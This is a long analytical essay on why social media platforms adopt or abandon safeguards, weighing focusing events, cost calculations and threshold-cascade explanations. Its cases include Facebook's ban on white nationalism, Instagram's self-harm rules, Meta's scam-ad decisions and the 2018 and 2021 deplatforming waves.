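On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and injuring dozens. According to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook bans white nationalist posts, prominent right-wing and other figures*, he livestreamed the first attack on Facebook and had apparently written white nationalist manifestos. Twelve days later, Facebook announced a ban on praise, support and representation of white nationalism and white separatism.

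Campaigners had been asking for that ban since the previous year. In May 2018 the technology news site Motherboard published Facebook's internal training documents, which showed that moderators were to remove white supremacist content but leave up white nationalist and white separatist content. On 6 September the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and other groups wrote to the company, calling this policy misguided and inconsistent, according to Gizmodo. The Lawyers' Committee argued that the three ideologies were the same, that distinguishing between them left up posts that broke Facebook's own standards, and that the training material relied mainly on Wikipedia. The ban came 202 days after the letter. The delay may have been somewhat longer, since the Lawyers' Committee counts nine months of advocacy before the ban.

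Facebook was already reviewing the policy in September 2018, before the attack. Its *Standing Against Hate* (2019) attributes the change to talks over the previous three months, which would have begun in late December. Facebook said it had kept white nationalism separate because it was thinking of broader kinds of nationalism and separatism, such as American pride and the Basque movement. Its staff told Motherboard that they had consulted more than twenty academics and civil society figures, a few of whom disagreed with the ban. About three dozen employees worked on it, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, took part.

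Facebook's policy forum formally approved the ban on 26 March. If the forum kept to its fortnightly schedule, this was its first meeting after the attack. The vote may already have been scheduled, or executives may have rushed an unfinished proposal through. Only the company's internal records could show which. Keegan Hankes, an analyst at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, had no doubt that tragedy had prompted the ban, and told Motherboard that Facebook never seemed to respond seriously at any other time. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color Of Change, instead credited pressure on the company.

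Two details favour Kingdon's account over a simpler one in which the attack forced Facebook to act. First, the ban was an older proposal whose subject the attack made urgent, and it did not address livestreaming, the feature that had connected Facebook to the attack. Second, Twitter and YouTube would not commit to the same ban, according to Vice's *white separatism* coverage. All three companies faced the same event, but Facebook had a proposal close to completion. These facts are also consistent with the possibility that Facebook would have acted that month without the attack.

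### Molly Russell and Instagram's rules on self-harm

The second case comes closer to showing that an event caused a change. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, took her own life in November 2017, and her family later found that she had been viewing material about depression, self-harm and suicide on social media. Instagram, which Facebook owns, did not change its rules then. Some months before the case became widely known, The Telegraph reported that Instagram was recommending self-harm accounts to people who liked similar ones (Fortune, 2019).

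The BBC broadcast a report about Molly Russell on 22 January 2019 (Molly Rose Foundation, *BBC News Report about Molly 22nd January*). Her father, Ian Russell, said he had no doubt that Instagram "helped kill my daughter" (HuffPost UK, *Molly Russell's Father Claims Instagram 'Helped Kill Her'*). Instagram first restated its existing rule, which was to remove content that promoted or glorified self-harm or suicide. It changed that rule on 7 February, sixteen days after the broadcast.

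Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the decision in *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect the Most* (2019). Instagram would now forbid all graphic images of self-harm, including those that users posted to admit their own struggles, which it had previously allowed. It would leave up less graphic content, such as pictures of healed scars, but keep it out of search results, hashtags and recommendations. *Instagram bans drawings and memes depicting self-harm* (Dawson, 2019) reports that in October Instagram extended the ban to drawings, cartoons and memes.

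The delay is hard to measure because the family had not asked for this particular rule. On 23 January their solicitor, Merry Varney of the law firm Leigh Day (2019), called for a full investigation into whether the platforms and their algorithms were contributing to suicides and self-harm. Ian Russell wanted to make people aware of what young users could find online, and the British government was urging companies to take more responsibility for such content. Without a dated request for a ban on graphic images from before January 2019, sixteen days is a lower limit on the delay. Counted from the harm itself, the delay would be more than fourteen months.

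Instagram had also based its old rule on expert advice that sharing their experience of self-harm often leads people to get help. Mosseri wrote that the company had concentrated on the person posting and needed to consider the effect on others who saw the images. After a new review, the experts still wanted young people to be able to talk about self-harm online, but they advised that graphic pictures could unintentionally promote it. The death and the coverage of it had drawn the attention of the public and Instagram's management to the effect on viewers. Mosseri dated the company's realisation to "the past month".

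The coverage meets one of Birkland's conditions, simultaneous discovery, because the public and Instagram's critics in government learned of the case together. The death alone did not meet it, so the focusing event was the broadcast fourteen months later. The broadcast probably had such force partly because a grieving parent named a specific company. Events of this kind depend on someone being willing to speak and on a news organisation deciding to report what they say.

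### Events that change nothing

In both cases a change followed a shocking event, and a theory tested only on such cases will always appear to work. Suppose a platform makes an important rule change in one two-week period out of ten, for reasons unrelated to the news. If fifty shocking events occur, about five will be followed by a rule change within two weeks by chance. A researcher who looked only at those five could persuasively attribute each change to the event before it, even though the events had no effect.

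At Facebook, a rule change could follow a shocking event by coincidence. Kettemann and Schulz followed fifteen rule changes in progress there in 2019 alone, so some change is likely to come soon after almost any event. The link is more convincing when the rule concerns the same subject as the event, as in both cases here, but Facebook was under criticism over extremism and self-harm much of the time.

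Research on governments shows that shocking events often fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings regularly dominate the American political agenda but seldom lead to a change in policy, because opposing groups fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. Most disasters bring more critical coverage and official attention, but many have no further effect. Ananny and Gillespie mention several public outcries against platforms, over subjects including violent videos and Facebook's experiment on users' emotions, and note that such protests sometimes end with only a quick apology.

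A fair test would start with a list of events chosen for their severity and suddenness, before anyone checked what the companies did next. It would compare the rate of rule changes after those events with the usual rate, and count the changes that no such event prompted, such as Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial. No such list exists for platforms. A study of American gun laws shows how to run such a test.

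### Mass shootings and the direction of change

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law, and compared them with 169 mass shootings. They counted a shooting only if it killed at least four people other than the attacker, at least three of whom were not relatives or romantic partners of the attacker, and was unconnected to gangs or other crime.

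They then compared how legislation changed in states that had just had a mass shooting with how it changed over the same period in the others, an approach known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is:

expected bills = exp(state + year + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year + controls)

The state term accounts for permanent differences between states such as Texas and Vermont, and the year term accounts for anything that affected the whole country. The coefficient β estimates the shooting's effect after these adjustments. A β of 0.14, for example, would mean about 15% more bills, since exp(0.14) is roughly 1.15. The design depends on the timing of shootings being close to random. In support of this, the researchers found that only unemployment, out of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, predicted shootings. They also found that the effect disappeared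 when they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random.

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by 15%, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths over the period studied, but each of those deaths affected the number of bills about as much as 125 ordinary gun homicides, though the researchers call this estimate imprecise. News coverage seems to account for part of the difference. An extra hour of gun-related stories on the evening news in the ten days from the shooting was associated with 13% more bills. These findings support the first half of the theory, that shocking events draw attention far out of proportion to the harm they do.

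Luca and colleagues found that where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting increased the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions by 115%. They found no significant effect on such laws under Democrats, and no significant effect overall on laws tightening restrictions. Laws tightening restrictions did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result rests on only eleven cases.

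These findings about direction are less certain than those about the number of bills. Pairs of hired readers classified each law from a short summary without knowing the purpose of the study, and they agreed only 52% of the time. The analysis of direction therefore uses 37% of the laws. When both readers agreed that a law tightened or loosened restrictions, their classification matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The study also cannot detect any effect that a shooting has on the whole country at once, because the year term removes it. A study of platforms would have the same problem because an event like Christchurch reaches every company on the same day.

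The most likely explanation for the direction of change is close to Birkland's. Supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents in those years, wrote more letters and gave more money. Gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Republican legislators also had a proposal that fitted the event, which was to arm more people who might stop an attacker. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates, now better organised, to have specific policies ready after future shootings.

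Facebook's rule on white nationalism has a similar history. In August 2017, a white supremacist killed Heather Heyer, a counter-protester, at a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In response, Facebook clarified its policies, drawing a disputed distinction between white supremacy and white nationalism and expressly permitting white nationalist posts. The guidance appeared in internal training documents, so civil rights groups could not argue against it until Motherboard published them nine months later.

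## The view that firms change when refusing costs more

A company that turns down a safeguard for years may have noticed the problem, understood the request and worked out that refusing cost less than agreeing. On this view, the delay is deliberate and ends when the costs change. An incident or a campaign matters only to the extent that it changes those costs.

In symbols, a firm adopts a safeguard when

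p × L > C

Here p is the probability of a penalty in a given year, L is the size of the penalty, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard. The penalty may be a fine, lost advertising, a damaged reputation, or a court judgment of the kind AI developers now risk.

Take a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and a penalty of $500 million. Dividing the cost by the penalty gives 4%, the probability at which the firm should switch. Suppose the risk rises by half a percentage point a year:

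| Year | Probability of the penalty | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | $12.5 million | Refuse |
| 2 | 3.0% | $15.0 million | Refuse |
| 3 | 3.5% | $17.5 million | Refuse |
| 4 | 4.0% | $20.0 million | Indifferent |
| 5 | 4.5% | $22.5 million | Adopt |

In year 5 the risk grows by the same half point as before, yet the firm goes from no safeguard to a complete one. Its managers may have watched the risk closely all along and never disagreed, so a sudden change doesn't prove that the firm was slow to notice or decide.

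The same arithmetic can lead a firm to adopt several rules at once. If an election raises the probability of a $500 million penalty from 3% to 6% overnight, every safeguard that would avert the penalty and costs between $15 million and $30 million a year becomes worth adopting on the same day.

Real safeguards rarely remove a risk completely. A safeguard that halved the probability of the penalty would be worth its cost only if that probability was above 8% to begin with. The firm should drop a fully effective safeguard when the risk falls back below 4%, unless dropping it has its own cost. If the resulting bad publicity would cost $5 million a year, the firm would keep the safeguard until the risk fell below 3%.

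### Campaigners and the threat of law

Private politics means direct pressure on a firm from campaigners, customers, advertisers or staff to change its conduct, without legislation. Baron's *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) sets out a formal theory in which campaigners' influence comes from the possibility that the public will support them. It distinguishes concessions that a firm makes for profit, out of altruism or under threat, though all three can look the same from outside.

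Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, describes how campaigners pick their targets. They do best against firms that sell consumer goods, especially where customers can easily switch brands, and against multinationals, which they can punish in one country for actions in another. Shell was such a target in 1995, when its British arm planned to sink the Brent Spar, a 14,500-ton oil storage facility, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April, and German television showed them soaked by the sea. By June, sales at German Shell stations had dropped by 20 to 30%, and Shell abandoned the plan that month.

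Baron thinks most boycotts probably fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But he also warns against judging private politics by the number of campaigns. An American president vetoes few bills because Congress adjusts its bills in advance, and firms similarly change their practices to avoid becoming targets. Amer and Bonardi suggest that these early changes may affect an industry more than firms' reactions to actual attacks. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't count boycotts that firms prevented by changing early.

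Firms can also adopt rules to forestall a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) base their argument on the cost of political action to consumers. In a simplified version, suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers and lobbying for it would cost them 30. A voluntary rule worth slightly more than 70 would leave them too little to gain from lobbying. If better organisation cut the cost of lobbying to 10, the rule would have to be worth slightly more than 90. Voluntary rules should therefore appear when a law looks likely but has not passed, and they should be weaker than the law. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership increased.

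Boycotts seem to work more through reputation than through lost sales. King (2008) studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that they succeeded more often when they got heavy press coverage, especially when the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. But a firm can also try to protect its reputation without giving in. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted companies' press releases about good works, such as disaster relief and diversity programmes, for 221 boycotts of publicly traded companies. The average rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott to 3.37 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. The increase was larger when newspapers covered the boycott more. In terms of the inequality, these firms were trying to reduce the penalty instead of making the change.

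### Advertisers, staff and governments

According to Hill (2019) in *Empire and the megamachine*, advertisers have obvious power over social media companies because they provide more than 85% of the companies' earnings. In 2017, major brands found their advertisements beside violent and otherwise objectionable material, particularly on YouTube. Several, including Procter & Gamble, stopped advertising on social media for months or longer. The US Senate also held hearings that year on Russian disinformation. The companies responded to both pressures by spending more on human moderators and on software that detects unacceptable content, but Hill argues that they addressed advertisers' concerns faster than legislators' concerns. Advertisers wanted "brand safety", meaning distance between their advertisements and anything that might offend their customers, which is different from user safety.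 The changes also affected how much educational and LGBTQ videos could earn.

The boycott of Facebook in July 2020 had a more mixed result. Businesses joined it over the company's hate speech policies, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Steinsson (2025), in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*, reports that Facebook quickly widened its hate speech rules but made exceptions for prominent politicians, so that President Trump's posts could stay up. The journalist Andrew Marantz attributed the exception to a calculation that Trump, if banned, would probably retaliate with burdensome regulation and might call for a boycott of his own. Caplan records that the organisers dismissed the company's promises as "spin". The boycott may have helped bring about Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial, which came months later, in October.

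Pressure from staff is hard to separate from other pressure. Worker representatives on the supervisory board of Shell Germany expressed "concern and outrage" about the Brent Spar on 22 May 1995, but Shell gave way only after the boycott had cut into sales and the German economics minister had announced that his ministry would join it. Reddit offers a clearer example of people withholding their labour, although they were volunteers. They moderate the site's thousands of discussion forums and can close them to the public. They did so in 2015 and 2023, in disputes that did not concern a safeguard. The first followed the firing of a popular employee, and the chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologised and resigned. The second was over new charges for access to the site's data, and management waited for the protest to end. Steinsson suggests that a mass departure was unlikely because ordinary users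 cared little about the charges.

Meta's documents on scam advertising show the costs involved in government pressure in unusual detail. Regulators want platforms to check every advertiser's identity before accepting its advertisements, which is known as universal advertiser verification. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of its revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which reported Reuters' findings from the documents. On annual revenue of $164.5 billion, the upper estimate comes to $7.9 billion a year.

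Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, Gulf Times reported. Refusing verification was therefore much cheaper, even if a fine was certain. The leadership decided to act only when regulators were about to, and Meta introduced verification where the law required it, as in Taiwan and Singapore. In Taiwan, it complied after regulators threatened fines, according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that its policy was to act only if forced, and the company called the documents a "selective view".

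Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham report that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. The victims bore those losses, and Meta factors them into its decisions only if someone makes it pay for them. In an internal analysis, Meta estimated that European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion (Carrier Management, 2025). A penalty of that size could make verification worthwhile.

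Companies can also make a penalty less likely without adopting the safeguard. According to documents that SiliconANGLE describes, Meta cleaned up its ad library, and a government then did not impose verification. Meta later wrote a "global playbook" and used the same method in the United States, Europe, India, Australia and Brazil.

### Why large platforms stop responding to users

Facebook once feared its users more than anyone else. Steinsson argues that a young platform has to listen to its users because they can leave, and the platform is worth little without them. As it grows, leaving becomes harder because each user would have to persuade friends to move too. Businesses and governments then become the main source of pressure because they can still harm the platform through boycotts, lawsuits and regulation. Users who want a change have to persuade an advertiser or a legislator to take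 it up.

Facebook's early history fits this account. In 2007 its Beacon programme started showing people's purchases to their friends without permission, and Facebook withdrew the feature within a month of protests. It backed down again after protests over its terms of service in 2009 and its privacy settings in 2010. By early 2011 its main rival, Myspace, was collapsing, and that summer Facebook began to remove users' ability to untag themselves from photographs. It shelved the change after learning that Google was preparing a competing network, Google+. Sheryl Sandberg wrote to colleagues: "For the first time, we have real competition and consumers have real choice". Another executive called it a time to "AVOID controversy".

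Facebook had also promised in 2009 to let users vote on rule changes, and the result would be binding if 30% of them took part. Turnout was about 0.3%. In 2012 the company proposed abolishing the votes. 88% of voters objected, but they made up less than 0.1% of users, and Facebook went ahead. Its research had shown early that year that Google+ was no longer a serious competitor. Facebook thus kept one protection while users had somewhere else to go and removed another once they didn't, as this view predicts. However, the emails Steinsson uses come from antitrust suits against Facebook, and the plaintiffs had good reason to quote the most incriminating passages.

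Reddit's record suggests that a platform may do only as much as it must to quiet outside critics. In September 2011, CNN reported on a Reddit forum devoted to sexualised pictures of underage girls. Management defended the policy that allowed the forum, then banned the forum less than two weeks later. Copies soon appeared, and Reddit let them stay. Steinsson found the same pattern with other forums, and concludes that the bans were aimed at critics who would not notice the copies. If so, Reddit removed what might drive away advertisers or lead to lawsuits, but left much of the harm in place.

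### Meta's rollback of January 2025

If firms adopt safeguards because the penalties for refusing have grown, they should drop those safeguards when the penalties shrink. Meta's announcement of 7 January 2025 is a good test of this view because the company removed several protections when the political penalties had plainly changed.

Besides loosening its hate speech rules, Meta ended its use of outside fact checkers in the United States and replaced them with a system in which users write and rate corrections. It narrowed enforcement to illegal content and severe violations, and brought political content back into people's feeds. Meta planned to move its moderation teams from California to Texas to answer complaints of liberal bias, but Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* pointed out that Meta already had moderators in Texas and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had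 set the policies.

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two months before the announcement and would take office thirteen days after it. Zuckerberg had met him at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, around Thanksgiving. The week before the announcement, Joel Kaplan, a longtime Meta executive and Republican operative, had replaced Nick Clegg as head of public policy.

Zuckerberg (2025) gave different reasons in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the video announcing the changes. He presented the changes as a return to "our roots around free expression" after governments and traditional media had "pushed to censor more and more". He said that Meta's systems made too many mistakes and described the election as a "cultural tipping point". He also accepted that the company would be "catching less bad stuff".

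The timing favours the calculation view. Meta moved after the election but before the new administration could do anything, so it was responding to consequences it expected. Keeping the old rules had also become risky, since the incoming president regarded them as censorship. Facebook had already declined to act against Trump's posts in 2020, when it had similar reasons to fear him. Meta also ended fact-checking only in the United States. A company acting only on principle would have less reason to limit the change to one country, though Meta may have been starting there.

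But Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said. He had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University five years earlier, and in 2024 he wrote to the Republican congressman Jim Jordan that the Biden administration had wrongly pressured Meta to remove posts about Covid-19. *Connecting the Dots Between Biden’s Jawboning and Meta’s Policy Changes* (2025), published by the conservative think tank AEI, interprets the rollback as partly a reaction to that pressure. Both explanations could be true, since a chief executive who disliked the rules could have kept them while dropping them was dangerous and removed them once it was safe.

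The theory could account for this by counting a leader's dislike of a rule as one of the rule's disadvantages. But it could then fit almost any decision, unless there is independent evidence of what the leader wanted, such as the Georgetown speech.

The friction view may also explain part of the case. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, said Meta's changes closely matched recommendations it had made in 2024, so at least some of them were requests that had been waiting. But nearly all the changes concerned speech that conservatives accused Meta of suppressing, and a general backlog would probably have included changes on other subjects.

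### Misjudged costs

Firms often get these calculations wrong. Facebook's executives expected users to accept Beacon, but users protested. Digg, a site where users voted on links, made a worse mistake in 2010 when it launched a redesign that its most active users had tested and strongly criticised. Management hoped to make the company profitable before a sale, but users moved to Reddit in large numbers and Digg never recovered its position.

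Executives may even mistake something that raises a risk for something that lowers it. McDonnell and King found that highly regarded firms that had already publicised many good works increased that publicity less after a boycott, apparently because they believed their reputation would protect them. Yet King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that a reputation for responsibility makes a firm more likely to be targeted, because its misconduct stands out more and targeting it brings campaigners more attention.

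A defender of the calculation view can reply that firms respond to the penalty they expect, even if the expectation is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose managers believe that the probability of the penalty is 1% when it is really 6%. They refuse, although the true expected penalty is $30 million and the safeguard costs $20 million. A scandal then corrects their estimate, and they adopt the safeguard at once, even though the danger has not changed. Jones and Baumgartner would call the managers' earlier ignorance friction, so this reply saves the theory but moves it closer to its rival.

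Dated internal estimates would be the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If a company adopted a safeguard within weeks of its own estimate crossing the break-even point, calculation would explain the timing. If the estimate had been well above that point for years, something in the organisation must have delayed the decision.

Meta's scam documents come closest to providing such evidence, and they favour calculation. The company knew about the problem, because in 2025 it gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its risks. It had also worked out the cost of verifying advertisers and was already verifying them in Taiwan and Singapore. Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. A difference in the law can explain why Meta verified advertisers in some countries and not in others, but friction inside the company can't easily explain it. According to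 Fortune (2025), Meta also capped the revenue it would give up to fight suspicious advertisements at 0.15% of its total, or about $135 million.

Where no such documents exist, the length of time campaigners have been making a request may help distinguish the two views. On the calculation view, a firm considers only present and future penalties, so two companies that face the same risk today should act at about the same time, even if campaigners have pressed one for ten years and the other for one. On the friction view, pressure accumulates, so the company pressed for ten years should move first and change more.

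## The view that each firm waits for the others

How much a firm risks by adopting a safeguard depends partly on how many competitors already have it. The first firm to adopt it may lose users to the others and faces all the criticism alone. If no firm wants to go first, an industry can go for years without a safeguard that most of its members would accept. Once one firm adopts it, the rest may follow within days.

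### Why going first costs more

In August 2018 most large platforms removed the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who ran the site Infowars. Some of his audience moved to the outlets that remained, which shows what a company would have faced by acting alone. Apple and Google had taken down his shows but kept the Infowars app in their app stores. Newton (2018), in The Verge's newsletter *The Interface*, reported that the app rose from 47th to fourth place among Apple's news apps in two days.

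The removals also brought accusations of political bias. The Drudge Report, a conservative news site, called the companies the "ANTI-SOCIALS" in a banner headline, according to CNN (2018). Four companies shared criticism that a company acting alone would have faced by itself.

A ban also sets a precedent that the company must defend. Jones's supporters asked which outlets would be next, and journalists asked why the app was still available. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, gave a similar reason for leaving Jones's account up. Fortune (2018) quoted his promise to hold Jones to the same standard as everyone else and avoid "one-off actions to make us feel good in the short term".

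Acting second is easier because the company can see how the public reacted to the first ban and point out that it is not alone. Refusing also becomes harder once other companies have acted. CNN noted that Twitter was the only major social media company to take no action on the Monday of the bans. Newton described a common suspicion among journalists that the other platforms had been afraid to act until Apple gave them "air cover".

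### How a small difference can stop a wave

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), gives the standard account of situations in which each actor waits for others. An actor's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that actor does. It is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks.

Suppose five firms are considering a safeguard. Adopting it alone would cost a firm $50 million a year, and the cost would fall by $10 million for each competitor that already had it. As before, each firm adopts the safeguard when the expected penalty exceeds the cost.

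| Firm | Expected yearly penalty for refusing | Threshold (competitors that must adopt first) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $55 million | 0 |
| B | $45 million | 1 |
| C | $35 million | 2 |
| D | $25 million | 3 |
| E | $15 million | 4 |

Firm A adopts the safeguard immediately. This cuts the cost for B to $40 million, so B adopts it too, and the cost for C falls to $30 million. This continues until all five firms have the safeguard.

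Now suppose B expects a penalty of $38 million instead of $45 million, which raises its threshold from one adopter to two. C also needs two, D needs three and E needs four, so A remains the only adopter. The change lowers the total of the five expected penalties by 4% but reduces the number of adopters from five to one.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with riot thresholds from 0 to 99. Everyone riots, but if a person with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. He expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. In the stalled industry, a scandal that raised B's expected penalty by just $3 million would lead all four firms to adopt the safeguard, though an observer could likewise conclude beforehand that they were firmly opposed to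 it.

The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. Here r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the stalled industry, 20% of firms have acted and only 20% have thresholds of 20% or lower, so no other firm acts.

Firms can avoid waiting for one another by promising to act together, as AI developers have done in joint pledges. If B and C adopted the safeguard at the same time, each would have two competitors that also had it, and neither would regret the decision.

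The same process can run backwards, which Granovetter called a reverse bandwagon. If all five firms had the safeguard and A dropped it, only three of E's competitors would still have it, so E would drop it too. D, C and B would follow in turn. A safeguard that spread quickly through an industry may therefore depend on one firm keeping it.

A later study questions whether cascades are really so fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed individuals to act by chance a little before reaching their thresholds, or to fail to act after reaching them. The probability of acting was

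p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L the share already active, both in percent, and m controls how closely people stick to their thresholds. This slight randomness made outcomes more predictable, because someone usually acted early and closed the gap.

The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it helps less in an industry with few firms. Suppose m is 0.2. In a crowd of 100, a person waiting for one more participant is one percentage point short and has a 45% chance of acting anyway in each round. In an industry of five, a firm waiting for one more competitor is twenty points short and has only a 1.8% chance, so a stalled industry could stay stalled for a long time.

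### Imitation under uncertainty

Firms may also follow one another because they don't know what the right rule is. In their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell describe three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from regulators and others with power over an organisation. Normative pressure comes from the shared standards of a profession. Mimetic change is imitation, which *Institutional Isomorphism*, an episode about the article from the podcast Talking About Organizations, attributes to the need to reduce uncertainty.

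Technology firms are likely to copy each other's content rules because the rules' goals conflict and their effects are hard to measure. A company that can't tell whether a ban would do more good than harm may treat a competitor's decision as evidence. In the five-firm example, by contrast, every firm knows what it wants and is only waiting for the drawbacks of acting to shrink. A firm that just wants to avoid acting alone can write its own version of a rule, while one that is unsure what to do is more likely to copy a competitor's rule and the reasoning behind it.

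All the large companies that removed Jones cited hate speech, although the public argument had mostly been about false news. They could have been copying each other, but Facebook, at least, did not remove posts just for being false, so hate speech may have been the most relevant rule it had.

### Alex Jones, August 2018

Pressure on the platforms had been growing for weeks. In early July the CNN reporter Oliver Darcy asked Facebook why Infowars could still publish there if the company was serious about misinformation. Later that month the parents of a child who died in the Sandy Hook school shooting, which Jones had called a hoax, wrote Zuckerberg an open letter about the death threats they were getting from conspiracy theorists. YouTube deleted four of Jones's videos on 25 July, according to Quartz's *Apple, Facebook, and Spotify Ban Alex Jones’s Infowars*. Facebook removed four on 27 July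 and suspended him for a month, according to Osnos's (2018) *New Yorker* profile of Zuckerberg.

Apple removed five of the six Infowars podcasts on the night of Sunday, 5 August. Facebook took down four of Jones's pages at 3 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, and YouTube and Spotify removed him the same day. Nieman Lab lists Pinterest and the email service Mailchimp among the companies that followed, and notes that Stitcher, a smaller podcast service, had dropped all of Jones's podcasts before Apple acted. Stitcher's complete ban did not lead to a series of removals by other firms, but Apple's partial one did within hours. Firms probably give more weight to some competitors than to others, which a count of adopters does not show.

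The companies cited their own rules to explain their decisions. Apple said it "does not tolerate hate speech", according to MPR News (2018), and YouTube referred to repeated violations of its policies. Facebook's *Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2018) said that the four pages had received too many strikes, its term for recorded violations, after users reported more of their content. The announcement did not mention Apple, and someone who read nothing else would take the removal for routine enforcement.

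Zuckerberg later gave Osnos a different account. He said Facebook was still debating what to do when Apple acted, and that Apple's move made him think, "We need to make a decision now". According to a New York Times column summarised by Citi Newsroom, he sent his team a note after seeing the news, telling them that the strikes would count individually and the pages would come down. The strike system evidently let him decide either way.

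The evidence about the other companies is weaker. Dylan Byers, a journalist quoted by Gruber (2018), reported, citing unnamed sources, that the heads of YouTube and Spotify also acted only after learning of Apple's decision. Newton doubted that Apple deserved so much credit. YouTube and Facebook had already penalised Jones, and Newton thought each company's step reinforced the next. Since Facebook had suspended Jones nine days before Apple acted, Apple probably affected the timing of the removal more than the direction of Facebook's policy.

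Twitter held out although it faced the same public anger and could see what its competitors had done. Dorsey said Jones had not broken its rules. Salon's *Banned from Twitter, Alex Jones begs supporters to follow him to Tumblr* (2018) reports that Twitter suspended him for seven days on 14 August, after he urged supporters to get their "battle rifles" ready. Twitter banned him permanently on 6 September. Apple removed the Infowars app the next day, according to iMore's *Why Apple, Google, and Facebook deleted Infowars* (2018).

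### Reddit, Twitch and YouTube, June 2020

On 29 June 2020, three companies acted against hateful content, each citing its own rules. Reddit went first, adding a rule against promoting hatred based on identity and closing about 2,000 forums, including The_Donald, a large forum for supporters of President Trump. Twitch, a livestreaming service, temporarily suspended Trump's channel for hateful conduct. YouTube removed several white nationalist channels, including that of David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan.

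Reddit, Twitch and YouTube probably acted on the same day largely because of a common cause. The protests over George Floyd's death had put all the platforms under pressure over racism, and advertisers were joining the July boycott of Facebook. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had promised in early June to rewrite the site's policy on hate, so Reddit's new rule was not a response to what its competitors did that day. Twitch and YouTube were enforcing existing rules, which takes less preparation. Either could have timed its announcement to follow Reddit's, but the shared date doesn't prove that it did.

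### Donald Trump, January 2021

Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That evening Twitter locked his account for at least twelve hours, and Facebook then blocked him for a day. Facebook made its block indefinite on 7 January, Twitter banned him permanently on 8 January, and YouTube suspended his channel on 12 January. Facebook and Twitter cited the risk of further violence. Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it.

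Gowder (2023) argues in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* that Trump's conduct on the platforms did not fundamentally change between 5 and 7 January. The companies had tolerated similar posts for years, and Gowder suggests they may have feared retaliation. The 6 January attack on the Capitol made those posts look far more dangerous to every company at once. Trump also had only two weeks left in office, so he had less power to retaliate. The attack probably lowered the number of other firms each company needed to see act first (its threshold, in Granovetter's terms), in some cases to zero.

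Imitation may have mattered more for the later steps. YouTube waited six days, and by then Facebook and Twitter had already drawn most of the reaction. Dorsey wrote on 13 January that he did not believe the internet infrastructure companies had coordinated their decisions. He thought they had more likely reached their own conclusions or been emboldened by others' actions.

### Telling imitation from a common shock

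Granovetter illustrated the difference with the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street opening their umbrellas at the start of a shower. They are reacting to the rain, not to one another. He replied that some people do look at what others are doing, but accepted that a threshold model is of little use if nearly everyone would either act regardless of the others or not act at all. He also called it "tautological" to infer thresholds from the order in which people acted. Any five dates can be put in order, so this method would always show a cascade.

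The order of events is more informative when a follower moves faster than its normal procedure allows, or at an odd hour, as Facebook did at 3 a.m. A better test would be whether competitors follow a firm that acted because of something that affected it alone, such as a lawsuit. None of the three waves provides such a test, because public pressure reached many companies at once in each.

A company's public statements help show whether it followed a competitor only if it credits that competitor, and companies have good reason not to, because doing so would undermine their claim to be applying their own rules. Facebook's silence about Apple in August 2018 was therefore no evidence that it had decided independently. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told VICE News that he had never discussed Jones with another technology company. That may well be true, but Facebook could have followed Apple's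 public decision without any conversation.

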